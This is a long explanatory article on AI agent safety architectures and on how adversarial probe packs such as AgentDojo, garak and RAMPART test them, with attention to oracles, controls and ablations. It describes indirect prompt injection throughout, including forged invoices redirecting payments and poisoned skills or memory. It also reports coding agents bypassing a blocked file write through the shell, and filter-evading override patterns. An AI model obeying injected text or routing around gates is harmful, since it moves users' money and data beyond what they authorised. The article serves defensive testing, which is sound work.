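# Adversarial probes as tests of agent safety architectures, and why their results are not deployment metrics

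## What are agent safety architectures and adversarial probes?

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions through tools, such as sending email, editing files, running code or making payments, whereas a chatbot only returns text. An agent safety architecture is the set of components around the model that determine which of its proposed actions take effect. Designers often test such an architecture with adversarial probes, which are attacks prepared in advance, and count how many succeed. The count describes how the system behaved under those attacks in a laboratory, but it does not predict how often attackers would succeed against the same system in a working company.

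### From text to actions

A language model on its own only produces text. It acts through surrounding software, which Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) call the orchestrator in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*. The orchestrator parses the model's output, maps it to a defined action and carries the action out, for instance by sending a request to another program. The result goes back into the text that the model reads, the model writes its next step, and the loop continues until the task ends. Agents also keep state between steps and often between sessions. Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that every feature that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also gives attackers more to attack.

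For example, a company's accounts department might run such an agent. The agent reads emails from suppliers, looks up the invoices and proposes payments. To pay a bill, the model writes a payment request with a payee, an account number and an amount, and the orchestrator passes it to the bank.

The model receives the supplier's email as text, in the same stream as the company's own instructions. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. Anyone who can send the company an email can therefore add, below an ordinary invoice, that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent must pay all open bills to a new account at once. If the model complies, the attacker has moved the company's money without logging in to anything.

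In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places hostile instructions in content that the agent reads while working. Greshake, Endres and colleagues named the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on real products of the time, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. When a user opened Bing Chat beside a web page, instructions on that page could steer the model even if the user could not see them.

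### Why authorisation is the issue

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, call injection in an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem". They work for LaunchSafe, which builds agent-security tools, and their preprint has not been peer reviewed. The point holds up well in the payments case, where the transfer is what hurts the company. An ordinary program can often check whether anyone entitled to request a payment to that account did so, without judging whether the email looks suspicious.

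Computer security has long called the underlying fault the confused deputy problem. A caller induces a program that has more authority than the caller to misuse that authority. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, treats every agent that acts on someone's behalf as a potential confused deputy. The agent's authority is often large. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, checked today's agents against 116 operating-system mechanisms from standard textbooks. They found full counterparts for only 11. Another 65 were missing, most of them protections, and by default whatever the model wrote ran with the user's full authority.

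One response is to train the model to refuse injected instructions, or to put a filter in front of it that tries to recognise hostile text. Both can lower the number of attacks that work, but they still depend on judging wording that the attacker chooses. Narisetty and colleagues compare the situation with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. The solution there was the parameterised query, not better recognition of malicious input. It fixes the structure of a command before the user's input goes in, so the database cannot read the input as a command. Natural language has no grammar that would allow the same solution, and they conclude that software outside the model must enforce the separation between commands and input. They still regard training and filtering as useful layers, though without a guarantee.

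A safety architecture works from outside the model. It governs what the agent may do, in Tallam's terms, rather than what an attacker can get the model to write. In the payments case, the email may well deceive the model, but the architecture should still block the payment.

### The parts of an architecture

The central part of a safety architecture is usually a gate, which checks a proposed action against a policy before it runs. Suppose the invented company's gate releases a payment only if the account number is in the company's supplier register and the amount matches an open invoice.

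Permissions limit which tools the agent can use and what it can use them on. An agent without write access to the supplier register cannot add the attacker's account to it. In Tallam's design, permissions shrink each time one agent hands work to another, so an agent never has more authority than the one that called it.

Some designs also label each piece of text with its source when it enters the system and keep the label attached as the text is used. A gate can then refuse a payment whose account number came from an email, even if the number looks valid. A sandbox runs the agent's programs in an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network, which limits the damage if the agent runs code it shouldn't.

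An architecture can require a person to approve certain actions. In the system that *Agenra* (2026) describes, the software checks that an approval exists and that the agent has not already used it. It does not check the reviewer's judgement, so approvals from a reviewer who approves everything still pass. An architecture can also postpone a decision. The monitor in *Kairos* (2026) can hold an effect in a staging area and release or discard it later. A gate that must decide immediately will sometimes block legitimate work or let an attack through because it lacks the information to tell them apart.

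Some gates are language models rather than fixed programs. Many production agents use a second language model to review proposed commands, according to *Tether* (2026). Such a reviewer can weigh cases that no rule covers, but it decides by reading text that the attacker may have influenced. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a model-based permission monitor received text that the agent controlled.

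### The reference monitor

The standard against which security engineers judge a gate is half a century older than agents. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. A user with a legitimate account might be hostile and might run any program he liked. The report's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it:

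- It must be tamper-proof. If an attacker can alter the mechanism, its decisions are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, those programs have become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

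Anderson applied these to a commercial system of the day, Honeywell's GCOS III. Its hardware resembled a reference monitor in that it kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs relied on the supervisor, the core of the operating system, for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended. Even if the supervisor is counted as the monitor, it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

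The same failures occur in agents. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that the access checks were built into individual tools. When the file tool blocked a write, the agent could write the file through the command shell instead, so the check was not always invoked. Rules that a developer writes into the model's instructions, such as "never pay an unknown account", meet none of the three requirements.

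Closing every side path takes work outside the agent. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a design in which every route for changing the protected resource accepts only the gate's credentials. In the case of the payments agent, the bank would refuse any order without the gate's key, no matter how the order was sent.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitor enforces its policy whatever actions the agent proposes. The proof assumes nothing about how the language model behaves, but it does assume that every effect passes through the monitor and that the monitor correctly extracts from each event what is about to happen. The second assumption is easy to accept for a payment form with a field marked "account number", but much harder to accept for an agent that types shell commands. *Tether* lists the ambiguous meaning of such commands among the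 problems that earlier monitors left unsolved.

### Probes, packs and deployment metrics

An adversarial probe is one prepared attack together with a stated rule for deciding whether it succeeded. For the payments agent, a probe could be an email with a genuine-looking invoice and a hidden order to pay a different account. The rule could be that the attack succeeded if the simulated bank's ledger shows a transfer to that account. (Researchers also use "probe" for a classifier that reads a model's internal activations, which is unrelated.)

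A probe pack is a fixed collection of probes that a tester runs together against one system. The term is not standard, and benchmarks, scan suites and red-team sets serve the same purpose. Vocabulary varies between groups. Ghosh and colleagues, for instance, call a test scenario a "threat snapshot" and the scenario plus its attack text a "threat executable", and reserve "injection probe" for the point in the software where the attack goes in.

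AgentDojo is a good example. Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated settings (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) and wrote ordinary user tasks and attacker goals for each. They made the test cases by pairing every task with every goal in the same setting. The bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals give 144 cases, and the four settings together have 97 tasks and 629 cases. One banking task asks the agent to pay a bill from a file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. Test sets like this also grow. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations in AgentDojo, so a percentage means little unless readers know which set of attacks produced it.

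A deployment metric, by contrast, measures the system in real use, for example as confirmed unauthorised actions per million tool calls. Its denominator is the agent's everyday work, most of which may contain no attack.

Designers would presumably prefer deployment metrics, but a new design has no users to generate them. Tallam published an architecture in June 2026 with measurements of its policy engine, but left testing the full system against a live agent benchmark for later. Waiting for real attacks is also a poor way to test a design, since they may be rare and the victim may not notice them. Chu describes how a crafted document can corrupt an agent's long-term memory during a routine web search and alter its behaviour weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point.

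It would be unethical to test a payments agent by trying to steal from the company's customers, so Ghosh and colleagues want the adversarial phase to take place in an isolated sandbox. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) came somewhat closer to real conditions. Over two weeks, researchers and invited colleagues tried to break agents running in a live laboratory environment. A single successful attack is enough to show a weakness, but the paper concedes that showing robustness would take extensive positive evidence, and it presents its findings as an early warning.

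### Three claims after a clean run

Suppose the invented company's designers write a pack of 120 probes for the payments agent, covering 12 families of attack with 10 variants each. One family might hide instructions in an invoice attachment, and another might forge a note from the finance director. Variants within a family differ in the wording, the supplier or the sum. The designers run the pack against the agent behind its gate, and none of the probes succeeds. They could be tempted to draw any of three conclusions.

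"These attacks were stopped" is a claim about the run, which tested one version of the system with 120 emails. It is true if the rule for deciding success worked properly.

"This design stops this class of attack" is a claim about the design, and it covers emails that nobody has written yet. For the payments agent, the claim might be that no email, however worded, can get money sent to an account outside the supplier register. The support for this comes mainly from the system's structure. The gate compares the account number with the register and never reads the email, so the wording cannot matter, provided that every payment passes through the gate and no email can change the register. Anderson sharply criticized attempts to establish such a claim by testing alone. The Air Force already had "tiger teams" that tried to break into its computers. In his view, their successes revealed flaws,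 but a failure to break in would have left the system's security unknown.

"The deployed system will seldom be breached" is a claim about use. Whether it is true depends on who attacks, how often and how persistently, and on what the company changes after the test. It can be false even when the claim about the design is true. For example, a dishonest supplier who is already in the register can bill for goods that never arrived, and if the invoice gets into the company's books, the gate will pay it, as its policy prescribes.

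Narisetty and colleagues describe how the field took good scores on fixed sets of attacks as evidence of resistance to attackers. This interpretation failed once attackers adapted to the defences. A release decision requires more than evidence of resistance. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) calls safety testing essential but distinguishes it from readiness, because someone must still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether the organisation can enforce that decision.

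## How is a probe pack built, run and scored?

Building a probe pack starts with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, controls and can spend. For the payments agent, the attacker could be an outsider who wants money, can email the accounts department and roughly knows how the company pays its bills. *AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) defines a more restricted attacker for its benchmark of agents that work on a user's files. This attacker knows the task, controls one source of content and prepares one fixed text for it, but cannot watch the agent work, change the text during the run or see the judging rules. Any success rate from the benchmark describes attackers under those limits.

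The threat model also has to fit the agent. Ghosh and colleagues ask what the agent is for, what powers it has, where an attack could enter and what the worst outcome would be. They tested a research assistant whose tools could only search and read, so they left out attacks that misuse tools.

The testers next state the property that the design must keep, in terms that a program can check. For example, a program can check "no payment to an account that appears only in an email" by comparing the simulated bank's ledger with the supplier register, but nobody can check "the agent must not be fooled". Zhou and colleagues define the signs of an unsafe run before the run starts, and they write a separate condition for whether the agent finished its ordinary task. Testers who decide what counts as unsafe after the run can talk themselves into calling an awkward result harmless.

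### Entry points and attack texts

The designers then list every place where hostile content can reach the agent. Zhou and colleagues use six. The table below illustrates them with invented examples for the payments agent, and its last column gives the evidence they require before they accept that the agent encountered the hostile text.

| Entry point | Example for the payments agent | Evidence of contact |
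|---|---|---|
| User's message | A clerk pastes a supplier's note into the request | Delivery record of the message |
| Uploaded file | An invoice contains a hidden line with a new account number | Record that the agent opened or searched the file |
| Web page | A supplier's site announces "new bank details" | Request and response for that page |
| Skill (a package of instructions and scripts that the agent can load) | An invoice-matching skill includes an extra payment step | Record that the agent loaded or read the affected part |
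| Memory | A stored note claims that the supplier has changed banks | Record that the note entered the agent's context |
| Tool service | A currency converter's description contains a payment order | Record that the agent saw the description or result |

A pack that covers only one entry point can mislead. Zhou and colleagues hid instructions inside otherwise normal content and delivered them through several routes. The technique produced unsafe behaviour in 98.66% of counted runs when it came through a skill and in 46.53% when it came through a tool service. These are conditional rates, which leave out safe runs with no evidence of contact with the attack.

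Some attack routes are also hard to test in a single run. Chu surveyed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. The memory cases in *AGENTS4D* start with the false note already in memory, so they test whether the agent acts on a corrupted memory but not whether an attacker could corrupt it.

Designers usually write a probe by adding hostile text to an ordinary task without making the task impossible. Zhou and colleagues turned 76 ordinary tasks into 328 cases this way, using only combinations in which the text fitted its surroundings and its effect could be observed. Ghosh and colleagues had human red-teamers write the first attacks for each scenario, which also confirmed that the attacker's goal was attainable, and then used an automated attacker to produce variants. They warn that an attack that doesn't suit the application will probably fail and make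 the system look stronger than it is.

An attack's wording can greatly change the result. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, ran several kinds of attack text against the same undefended agent in AgentDojo. A template called "direct" never succeeded. The best hand-written template succeeded in 21.3% of cases, averaged over the four settings, and texts from a generator they had trained succeeded in 41.8%. The test set was small, with only 16 pairs of tasks and attacker goals for Slack and 14 for travel, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. But the gap between zero and 41.8% is too large to ignore, and a designer who had tried only the "direct" template would have seen no successful attacks.

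### Injection probes and evaluation probes

A hostile document has to get through several stages of an agent before it does harm. Ghosh and colleagues studied NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches the web and a document store, summarises what it finds, refines the summary with further searches and writes a report. If a tester plants a poisoned document in the store and the report comes out normal, the tester can't tell from the report whether the search never retrieved the document, a later filter dropped it, or the summarising model ignored the document's instructions.

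Ghosh and colleagues place probes inside the agent. An injection probe intercepts text passing between components and adds the attack. An evaluation probe reads the agent's state at another point and scores whether the attack has had an effect. Each scenario has one injection probe and as many evaluation probes as the tester needs. In the research assistant, they injected attacks into the user's request or the search results and scored the effects at three successive stages of summarising. With 22 scenarios, 21 attacks per scenario and five runs per attack, they made 2,310 runs and collected 6,930 scores.

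On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for attacks hidden in search results fell from 0.38 at the first summary to 0.17 in the finished report. The average for attacks in the user's own request rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44. A designer can conclude that the later stages help against poisoned documents but not against a malicious user.

The method assumes that the agent has already retrieved the malicious document, which a real attacker would have to make happen. Its results are therefore success rates given retrieval, and they will usually be higher than the success rate of an attacker who puts a page on the web and hopes the agent finds it.

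Testers of the payments agent could usefully monitor the model's proposed payment, the gate's decision and the bank's ledger. If the ledger shows no transfer, they can tell from the other two whether the gate stopped the payment or the model never proposed it.

### RAMPART, garak and AgentDojo

Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) announced RAMPART, an open-source framework that lets engineers write attacks on an agent as ordinary software tests. The tests can run automatically whenever someone changes the agent. When a red team finds a weakness, engineers can turn it into a permanent test to catch later changes that bring it back.

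Microsoft's *XPIA*, the framework's documentation for indirect injection, describes a test that places hostile content where the agent will read it and waits for any indexing to finish. The test then sends a harmless request that makes the agent retrieve the content. An evaluator checks whether each exchange achieved the attacker's goal, and the harness removes the planted content at the end. For the payments agent, the test would put a false invoice in a test inbox, ask the agent to pay the week's bills, check the result and delete the invoice.

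garak is a scanner for language models. *garak* (2024) likens it to Nmap, a program that finds machines on a network by sending packets and analysing the replies. In garak, a "probe" sends prompts to the system and a "detector" examines what comes back. A harness chooses the probes and passes the replies to the right detectors.

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, used garak to compare three language models that reason step by step with three that do not. They ran 35 probes in seven categories and sampled each probe three times per model. The average attack success rates were close, at 42.51% for the reasoning models and 45.53% for the others, but the gaps were much larger in individual categories. Prompts meant to elicit malicious web scripts worked 4.40% of the time on the reasoning models and 33.11% on the others. An automated attack that searches through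 many prompts worked 62.97% of the time on the reasoning models and 30.83% on the others. Seventeen of the 35 probes were variants of a single role-play trick, so any overall average depends on the mix of probes in the pack.

Krishna and colleagues scored only the text the models wrote. Such results measure a model's willingness to comply, but not how a gate would handle its proposals. To test an architecture with garak, the tester has to connect the whole agent as the target and supply detectors for the effects of its actions.

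AgentDojo, the best-known pack for agents, inserts hostile text at pre-marked positions in realistic content, such as the body of an email. Debenedetti and colleagues, who built it, described their own attacks and defences as relatively simple and expected others to add stronger ones. They also suggested limiting the length or format of injected text, since a real attacker may have only a short field to write in.

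Other researchers have since used AgentDojo in their own studies. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) used the banking setting, which has 11 tools, to study leaks of personal data. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in all four settings and compared two routes of attack. Zhu and Yang trained their attack generator on some of AgentDojo's pairs and tested it on others. They first dropped every user task with more than one place for hostile text, which left 71 of the 97 tasks, so their success rates are not directly comparable with rates from the full pack.

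### Live models and scripted proposals

The designers can run their pack with a live model, as in normal use. The model reads the false invoice and decides what to do, and the gate checks any action the model proposes. This tests the whole system, but it may barely test the gate. If the model ignores the invoice, no forbidden payment reaches the gate, and the probe counts as a failed attack even if the gate would have allowed the payment.

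Belio (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, tested the infrastructure around an agent by replacing the normal model with an "abliterated" one, a model altered so that it no longer refuses requests. He then ran custom garak probes against three levels of protection. Since the model would not refuse, any attack that failed did so because of the surrounding controls. Instructions to write the attacker's content into the agent's memory got through at every level. Belio's conference abstract gives no counts, so it supports the method better than any particular success rate.

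A tester can also remove the model and have the harness send the gate a prepared proposal, such as a payment of 4,000 euros to an unknown account, and record the decision. These runs take little compute and are easy to repeat. They also let the designers try awkward cases that a live model might never produce, such as an account number with extra spaces or one large payment split into several small ones.

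Scripted proposals contain only the moves their author thought of. A script that tested only the file tool would have missed the detour through the command shell that Li and colleagues found in coding agents. A fully compliant live model can find such detours by chance, but a model that follows an attacker's instructions won't necessarily invent a way around the gate.

It makes sense to run probes with both the live model and scripted proposals, and to report the results separately. A system that does well with its live model but badly with scripted proposals is relying on the model's refusals. Switching to another model could remove that protection, even if the gate is unchanged.

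### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

The oracle is the rule, program or judge that decides whether a probe succeeded. In AgentDojo, programs inspect the simulated environment after the run, for example to see whether money moved. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* favors this method over a language model's verdict, which it describes as less reliable. Checking the transaction record also means the result doesn't depend on what the agent writes, since an agent may report a payment it never made or make one without mentioning it.

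Other oracles read the record of the run, so they are limited to what the harness recorded. Microsoft's *Authoring Tests* warns that an empty list of tool calls means "no observations," not "nothing happened". If the connection to the agent returns only text replies, RAMPART's tool-call evaluator always returns "not detected", which counts as safe in an attack test. The framework therefore changes a safe verdict to "undetermined" if the connection returns only text and has recorded no tool calls.

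The oracle must also distinguish attempts from effects. Zhou and colleagues count a run as unsafe if the agent either attempts a prohibited action or causes its consequence. This rule suits a study of how agents behave, but under it a payments agent could fail a probe even though the gate correctly blocked the forbidden transfer the model proposed. To judge the architecture, the oracle should score what happened after the gate. Attempts are still worth counting, because they show how often the gate needed to block an action.

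Some goals can't be scored by checking a ledger. Ghosh and colleagues used a language model to judge, among other things, whether an attack had made a financial report give biased advice. They gave the model specific instructions for each scenario and allowed only scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. On a sample of 99 reports, its score matched a human label exactly in 76.8% of cases. It scored the attack higher than the human did in 9.1% and lower in 14.1%. Most disagreements were half a point, and the paper reports no significant bias in either direction.

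Low scores are the riskier ones for a tester hoping for a clean result, because each may hide a partial or full success. The default judge instructions in Microsoft's RAMPART can also hide successes. They require the judge to answer "not detected" when the evidence is ambiguous, which counts as safe in an attack test. Testers who rely on a model judge should therefore read a sample of the attacks it marked as failed themselves, as well as the reported successes.

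A probe can also fail because the agent never opened the hostile file. Zhou and colleagues found unsafe behaviour in 68.00% of all 6,560 runs, and in 75.75% after excluding inconclusive runs and safe runs with neither confirmed contact with the attack nor an explicit defence. The two rates imply that about a tenth of all runs gave no usable evidence of resistance but were still counted in the denominator of the first rate.

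### Repeated runs

A language model can respond differently to the same email each time, so one run per probe is often too few. The average score across runs describes a typical attempt, but the maximum is more relevant if a single success is enough. In the tests by Ghosh and colleagues, at least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios, including some whose average score was very low. They then instructed the assistant not to include unrelated links or text. This cut the average score by about half in a few scenarios where the assistant had been weak, but at least one attack still fully succeeded in each of them.

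RAMPART lets engineers set a pass mark, such as safe behaviour in at least 80% of runs. With five runs, an agent would still pass if one attack succeeded. That may be tolerable when the harm is a stray link in a summary, but a company would be unlikely to accept it for payments. garak's command line also has options for the number of generations and the evaluation threshold, so a report should give both settings. Repeating a scripted proposal against a gate made of fixed rules adds little, because the gate should return the same decision each time.

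### Legitimate tasks

The pack needs legitimate tasks alongside the probes, because a gate that blocks every payment would score perfectly against attacks and be useless to the company. The report also needs a count of false blocks, meaning permitted actions that the gate refused. Besides easy invoices, the designers should include the first bill from a new supplier, a supplier who really has changed banks, and an honest email that reads like an order.

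Zhu and Yang measure this by counting how many ordinary tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Microsoft's *Probes* describes a similar test in RAMPART. In RAMPART, "probe" means only a test that passes when the agent does what it should, and hostile tests are called "attacks", which can confuse readers of other work. Ghosh and colleagues show that their added instruction reduced risk, but they left its effect on ordinary work to later research.

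Completing the legitimate task is not evidence that an attack failed. Of the 4,461 unsafe runs in *AGENTS4D*, 97.38% also produced the work the user had asked for. In the payments case, the clerk might see that the agent had paid the electricity bill and have no reason to look for a second transfer.

### Control runs

A low attack success rate may have little to do with the defence. Zhu and Yang used their generator to attack an undefended agent running on models of different sizes. With the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, only 0.1% of attacks succeeded, but the agent also completed just 10.2% of legitimate tasks. Zhu and Yang warn against reading the low attack success rate as robust safety, since it partly reflects the model's inability to carry out tasks of any kind. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the agent completed 30.8% of legitimate tasks, and 41.8% of attacks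 succeeded. Capability doesn't fully explain the differences, because with a 14-billion-parameter model the agent completed 27.7% of legitimate tasks, but only 18.7% of attacks succeeded.

If someone had put a gate in front of the smallest model, nearly every attack would have failed, and the tester might have wrongly credited the gate. To avoid this, the tester does a control run that switches off the defence and changes nothing else, as Zhu and Yang did when they evaluated their own defence. If 90 of the payments agent's 120 probes succeed without the gate and none succeeds with it, the gate has prevented 90 successful attacks. The other 30 failed even without the gate, so they offer no evidence about it in that run, though scripted proposals could still test it against the same payments.

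As another control, AgentDojo gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, with no injection. If the agent can't send money even when its user asks it to, a failed injection isn't evidence that it resists injections. Testers also need to check the oracle, for example by making a forbidden transfer by hand in the simulated bank and confirming that the oracle reports it.

The report should list the system version, the threat model, the probes and number of runs, the oracle, the control results and the false blocks. It should also distinguish failed measurements from failed attacks. Microsoft's *Results and Reporting* gives every RAMPART run one of four statuses: safe, unsafe, undetermined or error. If the simulated bank crashes halfway through a probe, the ledger will show no stolen money, but the run counts as an "error" and the tester has to repeat it.

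## What can probes establish about a design?

A successful probe proves that a failure exists. If one of the 120 emails gets the payments agent to move money out of the simulated bank, that single result is enough to show that an attacker can steal money through the agent.

Once the designers have repaired the fault, they can keep the probe as a permanent test, as with RAMPART. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, suggest using frozen test cases this way for gates whose rules change. Before new rules go live, the company runs the old cases through them and lists every case that the gate would newly allow, deny or send to a person. Suppose the payments company adds a one-line rule that lets bills under 50 euros through without an open invoice. The list would show every old forged invoice that the gate would now let through.

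A pack can also support the broader findings that a stated property holds on the paths the probes take and that a particular component is responsible for it. Three 2026 preprints report evaluations of this kind, for the architectures Agent libOS, VeriWeave Govern and enclawed. In each, the designers tested their own system.

### A stated property on tested paths

Agent libOS is a runtime, the software that carries out an agent's actions, for agents that can load new skills, write their own tools and start other agents. Its main goal, as described in *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), is that acquiring new tools should not give an agent any new authority over existing resources or any new places to send data.

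The runtime allows an operation only if the agent has a capability, which is a record granting particular rights over a particular resource. The operation must also stay within the limits of the current task and the budget, and a fixed policy or a person must permit it. A person's approval can't make up for a missing capability.

Zhang tested the runtime with 33 tasks. Each had a scripted plan instead of a model, a list of allowed and forbidden effects, and fixed rules for judging the outcome. Some plans included attempts to gain authority by registering a new tool, starting a child process or reusing an old checkpoint. The full runtime completed all 33 tasks, and none of the 119 effects it produced was unauthorised.

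All 119 effects took place, and the count excludes attempts that the runtime blocked. The evidence that the plans were dangerous comes from three simpler arrangements that Zhang ran on the same tasks: a plain wrapper around the tools, a wrapper that asked for confirmation, and a filter by tool category. Each let 20 unauthorised effects through.

Zhang concludes that the scripts test the runtime but not the model's judgement, and that the results do not estimate risk outside the suite. The three simpler arrangements lack components by design, so their failures are weak evidence about commercial wrappers. Zhang also ran 12 tasks with a real model, and all 12 were safe and successful, but they used a single model configuration and a small fixed workload. Injected text could still lead the agent to take a harmful action that the task's policy permits.

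### Removing one component at a time

An ablation is a control run that leaves out a single component instead of the whole defence. Zhang ran one for each of three parts of Agent libOS. Without separation between processes' memory areas, two of 121 effects were unauthorised. Without the rule that limits what a child process inherits, one of 120 was. Without the approval step, none of 118 was, but one of the 33 tasks no longer succeeded.

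The approval step may still be useful. An operation goes through only if every condition holds, so removing one condition changes the outcome only when all the others are met. The 33 tasks evidently contained no forbidden operation that approval alone would have stopped. To test the step, a designer has to write such a case. For the payments agent, it could be a very large payment on an open invoice to a registered supplier, which only the finance director's refusal should prevent.

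VeriWeave Govern provides a larger set of ablations. It is a gate that allows a company agent's action, denies it, or sends it to a person for review. The gate denies any action that a matching rule prohibits. Otherwise, it sends the action to review if a rule requires review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches. It allows all other actions. Evidence means documents such as an approved change ticket, and the gate requires specific types, so several weak documents can't replace a missing one.

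Mohsenzadegan and colleagues generated 30 batches of 2,000 synthetic cases, each batch from a different random seed. The 60,000 cases covered five fields, including healthcare and financial services. Some contained attacks, such as outdated evidence, forged signatures or a harmless-looking tool substituted for a risky one. The complete gate agreed with the answer key in 98.88% of cases and never allowed an action labelled deny or review in the key. The researchers then removed six controls in turn.

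| Control removed | Wrongly allowed, share of all cases | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence requirement | 28.73% | 57.15% |
| Priority of prohibitions | 21.15% | 0% |
| Review of unknown actions | 12.84% | 14.27% |
| Human review | 8.90% | 0% |
| Use of the policy version in force at the time | 6.65% | 0% |
| Check for contradictory evidence | 0.08% | 0.67% |

Three of the removals left the attack success rate at zero, even though the gate wrongly allowed thousands of actions. That rate covers only cases that contain an attack, and the attacks in this pack evidently didn't depend on those three controls. A designer who looked only at the attack success rate could have removed the priority of prohibitions without noticing any effect. The gate would then have wrongly allowed about a fifth of all cases, and an attacker who discovered two conflicting rules could have exploited them.

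An ablation identifies which component stopped the attacks in a particular pack of probes. A component whose removal changes no results may still be a useful second barrier, or it may guard against an attack that nobody has written yet. Removing two components together can help separate these explanations, because removing a second barrier lets attacks succeed once the first is also gone.

### Planting faults

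Designers can also leave the architecture intact and plant a fault to see whether the system detects it. In *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, Metere (2026) used forged log entries to test enclawed this way. Enclawed is Metere's modified version of OpenClaw, a program that connects a person's AI agent to chat services and other tools.

enclawed logs each irreversible action that succeeds and compares the log with what really changed. Let *D* be the collection of real changes and *S* the collection of logged successes, with each entry recording a type of action and its target. If *D* and *S* are equal, the log is accurate. An entry in *D* that is missing from *S* means that something happened without passing the gate. An entry in *S* that is missing from *D* means that the log reports an action that never took place. If each collection has an entry that the other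 lacks, the gate may have approved one target while the action hit another.

The harness planted the fault by adding log entries for successful actions that were never carried out. In the payments case, this would be an entry that shows the electricity bill as paid when the bank has no such payment. enclawed detected all 200 forgeries and raised no false alarm on genuine entries. Comparing the log with real changes requires a trustworthy record of those changes, and it can't detect an attacker who only reads data, since reading changes nothing.

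Zhang tested Agent libOS by crashing it at six points in the handling of an external action and then restarting it. To pass, the runtime had to send each request at most once and leave any action with an unknown outcome for someone to review. It passed all six cases. A payments agent, for example, might pay a bill twice if it crashed after sending an order to the bank but before recording the reply, and then sent the order again.

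### When one team writes the policy, the attacks and the oracle

The forged log entries were one of four categories in Metere's evaluation. The other three have names such as "gate bypass" and "wrong target", but the harness tested them by sending chat messages and checking whether enclawed's text filters reacted. It made the messages from templates built around the patterns those filters search for. For example, every "gate bypass" message combined an order to ignore instructions with a fake marker for the end of the system's instructions, and the filter looks for both.

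In a test of 800 attacks and 800 legitimate samples across the four categories, enclawed blocked every attack and none of the legitimate samples. OpenClaw, which has no such filters, blocked nothing. Metere calls passing this test "a necessary lower bound, not a generalisation claim". A failure would have meant that the filters did not work on the patterns they were built to catch.

For a harder test, Metere asked ten language models to write the attacks. Several refused almost every request or ran into usage limits, so only four to six models per category supplied at least ten usable attacks. A message counted as usable if enclawed blocked it or if a separate list of patterns recognised it. enclawed caught 100% of the usable attacks from each of these models, but any attack that got past both checks was excluded and couldn't lower the score.

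Metere next added five patterns to the filter for leaked secrets and ran four of the models again. The number of blocked messages rose from 257.5 to 295 out of 400 (the half comes from averaging two earlier runs), yet the catch rate was 100% before and after. Some of the newly blocked messages may have been harmless, because the new patterns also match shortened or fake keys. But if any were real attacks, the filter had missed attacks in the earlier runs despite its 100% catch rate. Metere makes contradictory claims about the count, writing in one passage that changes to the filter can't affect which messages count as attacks, and in another that the new patterns caused more messages to be counted.

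VeriWeave Govern has a similar problem with its answer key. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge that the key for the 60,000 synthetic cases follows the same rules on evidence and review that the gate enforces. They therefore wrote another 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulations and had two people label them without seeing the system's answers or the team's draft labels. The two agreed on every case. VeriWeave's answers matched theirs on 80% of the cases, compared with 98.88% agreement with the key on the synthetic cases.

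In all 30 disagreements, VeriWeave sent a case to review that the two annotators would have allowed. The team's draft labels had also differed from the annotators' answers in 30 cases, all in the same direction. The gate and the draft labels were therefore similarly cautious, which an evaluation against the draft labels could hardly have revealed. Here the shared bias made the gate less convenient but not less safe. As the researchers say, two annotators and 150 constructed cases can't establish how regulators would decide.

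The same blind spot can affect the policy, the probes and the oracle. Suppose the payments company's designers think of fraud only as money going to the wrong account. Their policy checks the account and the amount, their probes try new accounts, and their oracle searches the ledger for unknown ones. If a registered supplier then sends a genuine bill and asks the agent to put other suppliers' prices in the payment's reference line, the gate releases the payment because the policy doesn't check that line. Even if a probe happened to cause this leak, the oracle would count it as a failed attack.

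Having somebody else write at least one of the three parts is more useful than adding probes from the same designers, which won't necessarily help. An outside pack such as AgentDojo has attacks and success rules that the designers didn't choose, and blinded annotators can replace the designers' answer key. A self-written pack is still good for finding broken components and checking later versions, but it is much weaker evidence that the policy covers the right dangers.

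### The argument from structure

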